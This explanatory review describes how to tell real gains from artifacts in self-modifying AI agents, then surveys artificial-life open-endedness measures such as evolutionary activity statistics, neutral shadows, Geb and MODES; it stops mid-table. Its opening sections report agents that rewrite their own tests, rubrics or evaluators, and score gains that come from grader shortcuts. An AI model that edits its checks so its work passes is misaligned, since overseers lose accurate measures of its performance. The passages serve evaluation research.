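# Measuring genuine open-ended improvement in self-modifying agent systems

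## Why a rising score is ambiguous when agents rewrite themselves

A self-modifying agent is a software system, built around a large language model, that makes lasting changes to its own prompts, tools, memory, code or tests. For example, it might fail a programming task, read the log and rewrite the instructions that led to the failure. All later tasks then use the new instructions. Developers track the effect of these changes with a score, typically the percentage of tasks solved. A higher score has several possible causes, and when an agent can also rewrite its own tests, these include causes that ordinary software testers seldom have to consider.

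### Model, scaffold and loop

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The scaffold, also called a harness, is everything else: prompts, tools, memory and controlling code. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write an agent as A = (θ, Σ), where θ is the weights and Σ is the scaffold. Many self-modifying agents edit only Σ, because text and code are quick to change and easy to restore. An edit counts as self-modification only if it persists, which excludes notes that an agent keeps during one task and then discards.

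Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran about the plainest version of the loop, in which a model rewrites the instruction it works under. One round goes like this:

1. Propose. The model reads its current instruction, a description of the task and four problems it got wrong, and writes four new instructions.
2. Run. The model works through a set of n problems under each new instruction.
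3. Score. For each rewrite, count the problems that it gets right and the old instruction gets wrong, subtract the reverse cases, and divide by n.
4. Keep or discard. The best rewrite replaces the old instruction if its difference is above zero. Otherwise nothing changes.

Larger systems edit whole programs, but they go through the same steps.

Selection, a term borrowed from evolutionary biology, is the step that determines which versions of an agent are used to produce new ones. It depends only on the score, so any change that raises the score spreads, whether or not the change is useful.

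An archive is the stored set of past versions from which a system makes new ones. A system with an archive does not have to build on the latest top-scoring version, and a version with a mediocre score may be the ancestor of a very good one.

A lineage is a version and its chain of ancestors. Tracing the lineage back from the final version separates the edits that version inherited from those on branches that did not lead to it.

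### From proof to measurement

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a theoretical machine that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that making the rewrite now yields higher expected future reward than leaving the code as it is. The machine must skip every improvement it cannot prove. For a real agent, this rules out nearly all improvements, because whether a new tool helps depends on the model's training and on the task. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) therefore replaces the proof with a benchmark score for coding agents that edit their own code, and current systems generally do the same.

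*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else when agents may be arbitrary programs. The proof builds a candidate that computes the gate's verdict on itself, then behaves badly if the verdict is "accept" and well if it is "reject", so either verdict is wrong. A correct gate is possible with time limits and a finite list of proposals, but it is correct only about performance within those limits. The paper also shows that a score can rise in every round while the agent gets worse, by constructing a chain of updates in which each step raises the score measured within the limits and lowers the true one. These constructions are artificial and don't show how often real agents go wrong.

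### Who controls the evaluator

The evaluator is the test suite, benchmark, judging model, or rubric (a written list of criteria) that assigns the score. How much an observer can learn from a rising score depends heavily on the agent's power over the evaluator. That power has roughly four degrees.

- The evaluator is hidden and fixed. The agent never sees the tasks and cannot reach the code that grades them.
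- The evaluator is fixed but visible or editable. The developers intend one unchanging test, but the agent can study its tasks and past results, or can reach the files that compute the score.
- The agent writes the evaluator. A coding agent may, for instance, write the tests that its own program must then pass.
- The system replaces the evaluator during the search, so that version 50 faces a different judge from version 1.

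Replacing the evaluator between rounds puts their scores on different scales, so scores can rise because of the change in evaluator alone. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that comparing two versions of an evaluator requires a fixed or independently anchored reference, because better internal scores cannot show that the newer version is more reliable. Formal proof does not solve this problem if the agent can edit the theorem. *L3M* (2026) points out that an agent can pass a proof checker by weakening the statement or adding an assumption.

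Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. In 14 of these studies, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and 8 of those 14 report no fixed outside reference to govern the changes.

### Four explanations of a higher score

Suppose a score has gone up after a hundred rounds. Four things, alone or mixed, can have produced the rise.

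Developers hope that a rising score reflects capability growth, which is a lasting gain, caused by the agent's own changes, on tasks and judges that the agent neither chose nor could alter. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) contains a fairly convincing case. The experiment started from a research agent called AIDE and improved its scaffold over many rounds, using Gemini 3 Flash to score the candidates. The researchers then ran the first and last scaffolds with two other models that had not been used in the selection. The last scaffold got higher private scores than the first on a set of programming contests with all three models. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark of machine-learning competitions, where the two scaffolds scored within one standard error of each other with the strongest model.

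Metric gaming means raising the score without raising the performance it is meant to measure. An agent can do this without intending to. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, examined the largest reported gains on twelve benchmarks and found that many came from a shortcut in the grading, such as a grader that gave credit for only one answer format. When they fixed the evaluations and rescored the same agents, the median gain fell from 17.6 percentage points to 0.8.

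Chance is harder to detect because the loop keeps only the best score so far. If a loop tests 99 proposals, none of them better than the original, and every score depends partly on luck, the second score has a one-in-two chance of being the highest so far, the third a one-in-three chance, and so on. Chen, Zhu and Zheng add up these chances, 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, and get an expected 4.2 accepted "improvements" even though nothing has improved. Keeping only the best score also means the curve can never fall. In *Parthenon Law* (2026), a study of legal agents, the raw scores of successive candidates swung by several points, but the best score so far rose steadily from 45.3% to 55.8%. Some of that climb may well be real, but its smoothness is no evidence either way. Small test sets inflate scores further. When Hu and Tang's loops used 16 problems for selection, their final scores were 13 to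 20 points higher than their accuracy on unseen problems. With 256 problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

Drift is change that accumulates in the agent, its goals or its standards without having been selected for real performance. It overlaps with chance, because a lucky score can get a useless edit accepted, which turns a measurement error into a lasting change in the agent. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the version they would replace. In their model of a simplified loop, if every proposal does slight harm and fresh tests in each round are too coarse to detect it, real performance falls by the size of the harm times the chance of acceptance, while each accepted change still registers as a gain. The decline did not replicate in their pre-registered runs, which reused one test set throughout.

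### A worked example

Suppose an agent writes 100 tests for itself and passes 60. After 99 proposed changes, it passes 95 of its current 100 tests. Its developers also keep 100 held-out tasks, which nobody uses to propose or select changes, and on those its score rises only from 60 to 62.

Luck could account for a fair part of the gap. A score of 60% on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.9 points, and the best of 100 equally good versions will score on average 2.51 standard errors too high, or about 12 points. Subtracting this from the gap leaves roughly 21 points. The 12-point figure assumes that each version's luck is independent, but versions tested on the same tasks share some of their luck, which usually makes the figure smaller.

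To find out why the score rose, the developers can run the first version of the agent on the newest tests. If it scores 93, the tests have become easier and the agent has hardly changed. The lineage can then help distinguish gaming, where easier tests survived because they raised the score, from drift, where they came in with other edits. If the first version still scores about 60 on the newest tests, the agent has learned something that raises its score on its own tests but not on the held-out tasks, and gaming is the likelier explanation.

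The 2-point gain on the held-out test is also uncertain. Given the variation between versions that Hu and Tang measured, a comparison on the same 100 tasks has a standard error of 1.7 to 4.5 points, so the agent may have improved a little or not at all.

Internal and external scores also diverge in real runs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes an autonomous system that managed another model's training over four rounds. Partway through, candidates were getting record scores on the internal metric without raising the external one. The system detected the divergence and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate, which it could do only because it had an external result to compare it with.

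### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Bounded improvement is improvement against a fixed external evaluator. Chen, Wang and Qu reserve "open-ended" for systems that also modify the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external anchor, and they find that nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed study bounded improvement. In an older sense, a process is open-ended if it keeps producing new and worthwhile results without levelling off. "Open-ended" has the older sense from here on, but the two senses are connected. A test of 100 tasks has a maximum score of 100, so a process that continues to improve past that point needs new tasks and perhaps new standards. If the agent supplies them, the evaluator is no longer fixed.

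The older sense of "open-ended" comes from artificial life, the field that studies living processes by building imitations of them, often as populations of programs that copy themselves with errors. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the field's aim in this area as reproducing in a computer the unbounded novelty of biological evolution. Artificial life researchers had to ask what counts as continuing progress long before language-model agents existed, and built measures such as evolutionary activity, which tracks how long innovations persist.

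### What a claim of improvement has to show

Researchers can claim genuine improvement only if they show that the gain appears when an external judge scores the agent, that it lasts, and that the agent's own changes caused it.

An external judge needs fresh tasks, and it should not share the internal judge's errors. Chen, Zhu and Zheng show that if the external judge shares a fraction λ of the internal judge's bias, the measured gain is off by λ times the growth in that bias. If the held-out judge in the example had shared half of a 21-point bias, the agent would have scored about 72 instead of 62. An average gain can also hide losses on individual tasks. *RecurSciBench* (2026) compared research agents before and after self-improvement on 20 held-out tasks. Overall changes ranged from −3.34% to +2.62%, and all 24 evolved versions, including those whose average rose, got worse on at least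 8 tasks.

Whether a gain lasts depends as much on the next update as on the current one. *Third Eye* (2026) therefore recommends measuring after both updates and comparing the results with an unchanged parent version. In one such comparison, over 32 runs, a method for choosing updates ended 0.27 points below the unchanged parent, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Showing that an agent's rewrite of itself caused a higher score requires a control. The score may have risen because the new scaffold uses more computation, or because many attempts can produce a good result by chance. A fair comparison gives the original agent the same budget. A stricter one repeats the whole loop with shuffled feedback to measure how much "improvement" appears anyway. Of the 90 studies that Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined, 37% matched the budget and 19% ran the stricter kind of control. The full loop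 was repeated, and the results of at least two runs independently checked, in 22% of the studies, and in 14% of a random subsample that a human coder also checked.

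## Counting innovations that persist: evolutionary activity statistics

Repeating a self-improvement loop with shuffled feedback gives an estimate of how much of a rising score is luck. In the 1990s, artificial-life researchers built a control on the same principle for populations of simulated organisms, which often have no score. Copying errors keep producing new variants in these populations, but most variants make no lasting difference. To find the ones that do, Mark Bedau and Norman Packard proposed counting an innovation as significant if it persists in the population and continues to be used. Harmful mutations tend to die out with their carriers, while useful ones pass from parent to child for as long as they remain useful, so an innovation's age is evidence of its value. Researchers call the measures based on this idea evolutionary activity statistics.

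### Activity counters

An observer first decides what to count. The unit is a component, which may be a single gene, a genotype (an organism's whole set of genes) or, in the fossil record, a family of related species. Every component gets a counter that goes up by one in each time step in which the component exists. The counters are bookkeeping and have no effect on the organisms. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, use them to define five quantities at time t:

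- Activity of component i: aᵢ(t) = the number of steps up to t in which i has existed, if i exists at t, and 0 if it does not.
- Diversity: D(t) = the number of components with aᵢ(t) > 0.
- Total cumulative activity: A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), summed over all components.
- Mean cumulative activity: Ā(t) = A(t) / D(t).
- New activity: N(t) = (1 / D(t)) × Σ aᵢ(t), summed only over components with a₀ ≤ aᵢ(t) ≤ a₁.

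The band from a₀ to a₁ is meant to catch components that are old enough to have proved useful but not yet among the oldest. New activity therefore reflects how fast useful innovations arrive, while total and mean activity reflect how much past success the population has kept.

For example, take five components over ten steps. V exists throughout, W in steps 1 to 4, X from step 3 onward, Y in steps 5 and 6, and Z from step 7 onward. The band runs from 3 to 4.

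| Step | V | W | X | Y | Z | D | A | Ā | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 2.33 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 4.00 | 1.33 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 4.33 | 0 |
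| 8 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 16 | 5.33 | 0 |
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 19 | 6.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 22 | 7.33 | 1.33 |

Total activity falls at step 5 because W dies out and its 4 units are no longer counted. Y disappears before it reaches the band, so it never contributes to new activity. The test also requires new activity because the total and the mean can both rise when no component newly reaches the band, as in steps 7 and 8.

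Total activity is also the product of diversity and mean activity, which can move in opposite directions. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) points out that a high mutation rate produces many components that don't last, so diversity is high and mean activity is low.

### The neutral shadow

Some useless components grow old by luck. To find out how many, researchers run a neutral shadow beside the real system, which is a copy with random choice in place of selection. Bedau and colleagues built one for Echo, John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. The procedure is as follows:

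1. Record the time of every birth and death in the real run, and the mutation rate.
2. At each birth in the real run, pick a parent at random from the shadow population. Its child inherits the parent's genotype unless a mutation gives it a new one.
3. At each death in the real run, pick a shadow organism at random and remove it.
4. Keep activity counters for the shadow's components exactly as for the real ones.

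The shadow organisms have no location, food or behaviour. Both populations have the same births, deaths and mutation rate, but being better does not help a genotype last longer in the shadow population.

The shadow also determines a₀. The researchers pool the activity values from the whole run and plot how often each value occurs in the real system and in the shadow. The real system has a smaller share of low values and a larger share of high ones, because selection preserves good genotypes. The two curves cross at a value a′, which is equally likely to have come from either system. If a_max is the highest activity in either system, the band is a′ ± 0.05 × (a_max − a′). In one Echo run the curves crossed at 210,000 steps, which gave a band from 170,000 to 250,000.

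A component inside this band could still be there by luck, since values near the crossing point are about as common in the shadow as in the real run. Bedau and colleagues therefore also subtract the shadow's new activity and mean activity from those of the real run. If the difference is negligible or negative, they treat the real system's adaptive activity as zero.

### Classes of evolutionary dynamics

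Bedau and colleagues sort systems into three classes by the long-term trends in these statistics. Their table gives only one form of class 3, in which diversity grows without limit. A footnote adds that unbounded mean activity, which they had never observed, would also give unbounded total activity. Channon's *Passing the ALife test* (2001) turned the footnote into two more rows, 3b and 3c.

| Class | Adaptive activity | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
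|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2 | bounded | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3a | unbounded | unbounded | positive | bounded |
| 3b | unbounded | bounded | positive | unbounded |
| 3c | unbounded | unbounded | positive | unbounded |

A quantity is "unbounded" here if its highest value so far, divided by the elapsed time t, stays above zero in the limit as t goes to infinity. This requires it to grow at least in proportion to time. Diversity that grew like the square root of t would count as bounded, even though it would never stop growing. A quantity is "positive" if its average over time stays above zero in the same limit. Both definitions concern infinite time, so a finite run can only suggest an answer.

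Echo never reached class 3. The researchers varied its mutation rate, the probability that agents interact, and a "metabolic tax" that drains the agents' resources. With almost no mutation, one genotype existed at a time and its age rose by one per step, but the same happened in the shadow, so subtracting the shadow's activity left nothing. With a mutation rate near 1, few children resembled their parents, and useful genotypes disappeared before they could spread. Both extremes were in class 1, as were runs with very little interaction and very low tax. All the shadows were also in class 1. Class 2 appeared at mutation rates between 0.0001 and 0.1, with an interaction probability of at least 0.5 and a tax between 0.15 and 0.4. In those runs, new and mean activity were well above the shadow's, but diversity levelled off.

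For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two fossil data sets, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms of life and one of 3,358 families of marine animals. Both cover the roughly 540 million years since the Cambrian period began. Both fall into class 3a because diversity grew despite the mass extinctions, new activity was positive, and mean activity stayed bounded.

This contrast between life and simulation is imperfect because the fossil data were not compared with a shadow. The researchers argue that a badly adapted family would usually die out before it left a trace, so any family in the record must already have been well adapted. That is plausible, but it means that the one natural system in class 3 was placed there without the control applied to every simulation. Recent fossils are also more plentiful than old ones, which by itself makes diversity seem to rise towards the present. Bedau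 and colleagues acknowledged this bias and left it for later work.

### Geb

Geb, a simulation by Alastair Channon, was the first artificial system to pass the test. Its agents live on a grid of 20 by 20 squares, at most one to a square, and can turn, move forward, reproduce with the agent in front or kill it. Each agent is controlled by a neural network that takes its inputs from the networks of nearby agents. Geb has no programmed goal, so an agent's success depends entirely on what it and its neighbours do.

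Whole genotypes were unsuitable as components because they change length and contain long stretches that have no effect. An agent's network grows from rules encoded in its genotype, each of which replaces one neuron with up to two others and specifies the links between them. Channon first used whole rules as components, but mutations often altered a part of a rule that made no difference to the agent. Each such mutation ended one component and started another with an activity count of zero. He therefore counted only the parts of each rule that identify the neuron to replace and specify the links, and only for rules that an agent's development would use.

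This choice of components ruled out classes 3a and 3c in advance. Geb limits the number of neurons per agent, and 400 agents leave room for only a couple of species, so the diversity of these components could not grow without limit. Geb could therefore pass only by reaching class 3b.

Channon ran Geb twenty times and reported a typical run in detail. It lasted six million time steps and contained more than 580 million reproductions. He recorded which components existed every thousand steps and ignored any that appeared in one record but not in the one before. The activity curves of the run and its shadow crossed at an activity value of about 142,000. Values that high were common in the shadow by the end of the run, so he moved the band up to 280,000–320,000. In the last million steps, less than 3.5% of the shadow's activity values were above the bottom of this band, while about 27% of the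 real run's were above the top. Total and mean activity rose much faster in the real run than in the shadow. New activity was positive in the real run but only occasionally and briefly so in the shadow. Diversity was bounded, and Channon classified the run as 3b.

Three of the twenty runs went differently. In two, the population fell close to the minimum of 20 agents that Channon had set to prevent extinction. When a population stays that small, which agents reproduce depends largely on chance, and the useful components disappear. In the third, members of the only surviving species stopped reproducing and moving forward, and only turned and tried to kill. When Channon added a few agents from other runs, they quickly displaced this species. He attributes all three failures to the small population and expects them to become rare in larger ones.

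Channon wrote that the prudent next step after the pass was to look for weaknesses in the test, and he found two.

### Repairing the shadow and the mean

The shadow population drifts away from the real one. They start identical, but after a million steps the real population consists of close relatives of successful components, while the shadow's components are scattered. A mutation in the real population is then more likely to produce another long-lived component because it starts near successful ones, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of selection.

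Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006), solves this by resetting the shadow. After every record, the shadow becomes an exact copy of the real population, including its activity history, and then evolves under random selection until the next record. The subtraction also moves down to the level of the individual component. In each interval a component gains 1 if it exists in the real run but not in the shadow, loses 1 if it exists in the shadow but not in the real run, and otherwise stays the same:

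aᵢᴺ(t) = Σ [Δᵢᴿ(k) − Δᵢˢ(k)], summed over all records k up to t, if i exists in the real run at t, and 0 if it does not.

Here Δ is 1 when the component exists and 0 when it doesn't, and R and S stand for the real run and the shadow. Suppose a component exists in ten successive records of the real run but disappears from the shadow in four of the intervals. Its raw activity is 10 and its normalised activity is 4. The length of the interval matters because a component with many copies can survive a short period of random selection, and its normalised activity would then not increase. Channon checked that even Geb's oldest components often disappeared from the shadow within a thousand steps.

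The crossing-point method for setting the threshold a₀ doesn't work when the shadow is repeatedly reset to match the real population. A component that is neither useful nor harmful is equally likely to disappear from either population, so its normalised activity is as likely to be −10 as +10. The most negative value in a run therefore indicates how high such a component's activity could get by chance. In Geb's runs no component fell below −30, so Channon set the threshold at 30. A component counts as new only once, in the record where its activity first reaches the threshold.

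The other weakness is the use of the mean. If diversity is bounded, a single component that never dies out is enough to make the mean grow forever. Suppose a population has three components, one of which is a million steps old while the other two are always replaced before they reach the age of 5. The mean age is above 333,000, but the median is at most 4. Channon therefore requires the median to grow as well.

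Geb had not clearly met this requirement under the old shadow, because its median activity and the shadow's both grew and the difference between them was inconclusive. In twenty new runs with the reset shadow, the normalised total, mean and median activity all kept growing in the typical run and new activity was positive, so Geb was again in class 3b. Fifteen runs were typical, slightly fewer than in the original test, but the evidence is much better. Of the other five, three came close to extinction and two stagnated when the only species stopped reproducing.

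Channon argues that longer genotypes alone could not produce the result, even though genotypes in Geb can grow without limit. If selection in Geb were random, the real run and its shadow would follow the same rules, and normalised activity would fluctuate around zero however long the genotypes became.

### Attempts to pass with uninteresting systems

A test of open-endedness should fail systems that are plainly not open-ended. In *Validation of evolutionary activity metrics*, Stout and Spector (2005) tried to break the classification by getting an "intuitively unlifelike" system into class 3. According to Channon's *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution* (2024), they tested populations that changed only by chance, evolution towards a fixed goal, and evolution towards goals that changed at regular intervals, first simple goals and then more complex ones made of several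 factors, but none of these systems reached class 3.

The reason is a trade-off between innovation and persistence, which Stout and Spector found when goals were simple. If the goal stays fixed, good components last but new ones stop arriving, while a goal that keeps changing brings new components but makes the old ones lose their value. To pass, a system must always need innovation while its earlier innovations stay useful, and a simple goal probably can't provide both conditions. Stout and Spector also considered it particularly important to normalise individual components, because this removes false passes that arise when the shadow and the real population drift apart. The failed attempts don't prove that no trivial system can pass, and Stout and Spector say that the scheme may still have shortcomings.

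Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), had already claimed to have found such systems. His "Urmodels" are toy worlds on a 256 by 256 grid, in which each species is a 32-bit string that spreads into neighbouring squares. He stopped the runs before the grid filled. In Urmodel 1, species only spread and mutate, so diversity grows but the results are identical to the shadow's. Urmodel 2 favours species that differ from their neighbours, and its new activity appears to decline towards zero.

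Maley argued that the other two models belong in class 3. In Urmodel 3, parasites adapt to a fixed landscape of hosts by matching the hosts' bits. Diversity and mean activity grew, and new activity was positive. In Urmodel 4, the hosts also evolve, and they benefit from not matching the parasites' bits. Diversity grew again and new activity was above the shadow's, but mean activity was bounded. Maley wrote that nobody would accept Urmodel 3 as open-ended, and concluded that the definition was incomplete.

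Channon rejects both claims. New activity in Urmodel 3 was lower than in its shadow, and he sees no reason to share Maley's expectation that it would later overtake the shadow. Mean activity in Urmodel 4 was also lower than in its shadow. Maley observed both models only while they were still filling their grids. The shadow comparisons alone are enough to reject the claims under the test's rules, because subtracting the shadow's activity would give a negative number in each case.

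The objection about growth is weaker. Maley had anticipated it, arguing that life on Earth is also still growing, since most of the sunlight reaching it goes unused. He argued that a fair comparison should therefore use models in the same phase. Channon concedes in a 2024 paper that diversity always has a physical limit, such as the number of atoms, and that calling diversity in nature unbounded means that life has not reached the limit yet.

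### Stability and rapid turnover

Urmodel 4 also shows that age is a poor sign of value wherever improvements quickly replace one another, a problem that a better shadow does not solve. When a host evolves a successful defence, the defence spreads, which puts pressure on the parasites to overcome it. Once they do, the defence is useless and disappears. Selection in this world shortens the lives of good components, so they can have lower activity than components chosen at random.

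Maley proposed counting components that spread quickly rather than those that persist. His version of new activity is the number of components that have more than p₀ copies and are younger than k₀ steps, with both thresholds set by comparison with a shadow. This measure would count an innovation that took over the population even if it soon lost its dominance. He did not test it on the Urmodels.

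The opposite error is to mistake stability for progress. Rechtsteiner and Bedau (1999), in *A Generic Neutral Model for Quantitative Comparison of Genotypic Evolutionary Activity*, describe a population of well-adapted genotypes that persists unchanged while no new genotype can get in. Its mean activity can keep growing although evolution has stopped. Normalisation doesn't correct this, because the genotypes persist on merit. Using the median doesn't either, because every genotype in the population is getting older. The separate requirement that new activity stay positive guards against this error, but readers can't check it if a report gives only total or mean activity.

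High activity doesn't mean high quality either. In a companion paper, *A Generic Neutral Model for Measuring Excess Evolutionary Activity of Genotypes*, Rechtsteiner and Bedau define excess activity as (observed − neutral) / neutral, so a system with ten times the activity of its neutral model has an excess of 9. They stress that excess activity has no particular correlation with fitness. When it rises, more of the population's persistence is due to adaptation, but the organisms may be no better adapted than before.

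Building a shadow for every new system is laborious, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Rechtsteiner and Bedau built a general-purpose neutral model with a few adjustable settings, such as population size and mutation rate. It closely matched purpose-built shadows in two simple simulations. In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues use a filter that keeps only components whose descendants survive for many generations. Channon objects that such a filter cannot serve the purpose of a shadow, which is to separate components that last because they are useful from those that last by luck.

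### What a pass establishes

According to Channon's 2024 paper, only two artificial systems, Geb and a simulated ecosystem by Pichler, had shown unbounded total activity, even without normalisation. Only Geb had also shown it with normalised activity.

Even for Geb, it is hard to say what the continuing innovations are. Channon could explain the behaviour he saw early in a run. The first dominant species turned in circles while trying to fight and mate, and neighbours of the same species stimulated one another's networks. Rebels then evolved that turned to face these agents and attacked them. Later networks were too complicated to interpret, and he could say only that the new species shared features with the old ones but were different. The activity statistics indicate that useful components keep arriving, but nobody has been able to confirm this by watching the agents.

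A system can also satisfy the formal definition of unbounded activity and still be very far from the richness that motivated the test. Because physical limits always cap diversity, Channon's current procedure also checks whether maximum diversity rises when the experimenter raises those limits. Geb passes, but the complexity of its agents, measured as the number of different active components in one agent, grows only with the logarithm of the limits. Channon estimates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach a maximum of about 53 active "genes" each, whereas a human has about 20,000 protein-coding genes.

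### The choice of component

All of these statistics depend on what the observer counts, and the same system can belong to different classes at different levels. For example, *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (De Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) reports twenty runs of the Tree of Life Simulation, a grid world in which agents eat one another and clone themselves. Each run lasted two million steps, and each value of an inherited property, such as a speed of 3, counted as one component. Raw total activity appeared unbounded in 8 runs, bounded in 4 and unclear in 8. After normalisation, total and median activity were bounded in all twenty runs, and new activity was mostly zero.

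The simulation may not be open-ended. But a speed of 3 can die out in one lineage and reappear by mutation in another, so its age is weak evidence about any particular innovation. De Pinho and Sinapayen suggest repeating the test with individuals or species as components. They classified the curves by eye and recommend a more systematic method, which would matter most for the eight unclear runs.

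Testing at several levels helps only with levels that somebody has thought of. An observer has to list the kinds of component before counting begins, so the statistics cannot directly register a new kind. Bedau and colleagues call this the "emergence" problem. Biologists avoided it with the fossil record because they classified the families afterwards, knowing what had evolved. For simulations, Bedau and colleagues expect major innovations to leave traces at other levels too. For instance, a count of cell types would have jumped when multicellular life began, even if the observer had no concept of a multicellular organism.

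## Measuring change, novelty, complexity and ecology separately

Evolutionary activity statistics classify systems by whether they have unbounded dynamics. Dolson and colleagues think that most attempts to classify systems this way have been unproductive. Researchers largely agree that no artificial system is close to being fully open-ended, so a yes-or-no test can't show whether a modification brought a system any closer. Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree. Their toolbox, MODES (Measurements of Open-ended Dynamics in Evolving Systems), measures four of its hallmarks separately: change, novelty, complexity and ecology.

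The hallmarks build on one another. A population has to change before it can produce anything new, and complexity and diversity can keep growing only if new components keep appearing. A fifth hallmark, in which separate organisms combine into a larger one, has no metric yet.

The change metric replaces the activity counters, which also rise in a stable population. If just over half of the components never change, even the median activity keeps growing, but the change metric would be low.

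### Keeping lineages that last

Mutation constantly produces variants that soon die out, and they would inflate any count of new components. MODES removes them with a persistence filter:

1. At generation A, give every organism its own label.
2. For the next t generations, let each child inherit its parent's label.
3. At generation A + t, list the labels that still exist.
4. Count only those components from generation A whose labels are on the list.

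Unlike a neutral shadow, the persistence filter needs only a record of descent, although its results arrive t generations late.

A small t removes harmful mutants, which seldom last more than a few generations. Removing neutral mutants requires a larger t. In a well-mixed asexual population of N organisms without selection, one individual eventually becomes the ancestor of everyone alive, and the median wait for this is 2N generations. If t is longer than the wait, only that ancestor passes the filter. If several individuals still pass, they probably coexist because they live in different ways. The wait varies so much that t would have to be impractically large to almost guarantee exceeding it. But selection shortens the wait considerably, and Dolson and colleagues mostly set t equal to N.

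At that setting, a population without selection would have more than one surviving lineage over half the time. No value of t removes luck entirely, because some organism becomes the common ancestor even when all are equally fit. This supports Channon's objection that the filter cannot replace a shadow. Dolson and colleagues accept that some drift passes the filter and see this mainly as an advantage, because drift can be an important part of evolution. One drawback is that MODES cannot distinguish bounded dynamics (class 2) from class 3b, where Channon placed Geb.

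### Finding the sites that matter

Two genomes may differ only in stretches that do nothing. To avoid counting such genomes as separate components, MODES disables each site of a genome in turn, measures fitness, and restores the site before testing the next. A site is meaningful if fitness falls without it. The component is the sequence of meaningful sites instead of the whole genome.

Suppose a genome has six sites, A to F, and a fitness of 10.

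| Site disabled | Fitness | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | yes |
| B | 10 | no |
| C | 12 | no |
| D | 10 | no |
| E | 10 | no |
| F | 4 | yes |

Only A and F count, because B does nothing and C is harmful. A second genome that differs from this one only at B is therefore the same component.

Suppose, however, that D and E do the same job, so that either can cover for the other, and that disabling both would cut fitness to 5. Single knockouts never reveal this. If a mutation destroyed D, E would become essential and the count would rise from two to three, although the organism had only lost its backup. Dolson and colleagues acknowledge that fragile genomes can appear more complex than robust ones for this reason.

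How to disable a site depends on the system. In some systems, deleting a site shifts the others and changes what they do, so the experimenter has to replace the site with a blank that has no effect.

### The four metrics

Let F be the set of components that pass the filters at the current timepoint, F′ the set that passed at the previous timepoint, and S the set that passed at any earlier timepoint.

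- Change = the number of components in F that are not in F′.
- Novelty = the number of components in F that are not in S.
- Complexity = the highest number of meaningful sites in any component in F.
- Ecology = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c), summed over all components c in F, where P(c) is the proportion of F that c occupies.

Comparing change with novelty reveals cycling. If the filtered set goes from {X, Y} to {Y, Z} and back to {X, Y}, change is 1 at both steps. Novelty is 1 at the first step, when Z appears, and 0 at the second, because X had already appeared.

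The ecology formula is Shannon entropy, a measure of diversity that rises with the number of types and with how evenly the population is divided among them. Four equally common types give −4 × 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = 2 bits. If one type makes up 70% of the population and three others 10% each, the entropy is 0.36 + 3 × 0.33, or about 1.36 bits. A population with a single type has an entropy of 0. Dolson and colleagues would have preferred to count the distinct pieces of information about the environment held across the whole population, but this takes too much computation in many systems, so they use entropy instead. Entropy doesn't measure how types interact, so four equally common types score 2 bits whether or not they depend on one another.

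Researchers can also use the metrics to classify systems by whether their complexity or diversity is bounded. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting several mathematical curves to the data and taking the limit of the best-fitting one, instead of judging by eye whether a line is levelling off.

### Tests on NK landscapes

Dolson and colleagues tried the metrics on two systems whose behaviour was already well understood. The simpler one, the NK landscape, assigns a fitness to every string of N bits. Each bit's contribution depends on its own value and the values of the next K bits, so a higher K makes the landscape more rugged, with more peaks. The baseline had 20 bits, K = 3, a population of 200 and a mutation rate of 0.05 per bit.

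Eight variants each changed one feature: a K of 10, genomes of 100 bits, a lower or higher mutation rate (0.005 or 0.1), a smaller or larger population (20 or 1,000), a fitness function that switched between two landscapes every 500 generations, and "fitness sharing", in which similar organisms reduce one another's fitness.

In the baseline, change fell close to zero and novelty had stopped in all but one run by the end, as expected of a population that has settled on a peak. Three variants stood out at the final timepoint. The effect sizes below are differences from the baseline, measured in baseline standard deviations. Roughly, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

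| Variant | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
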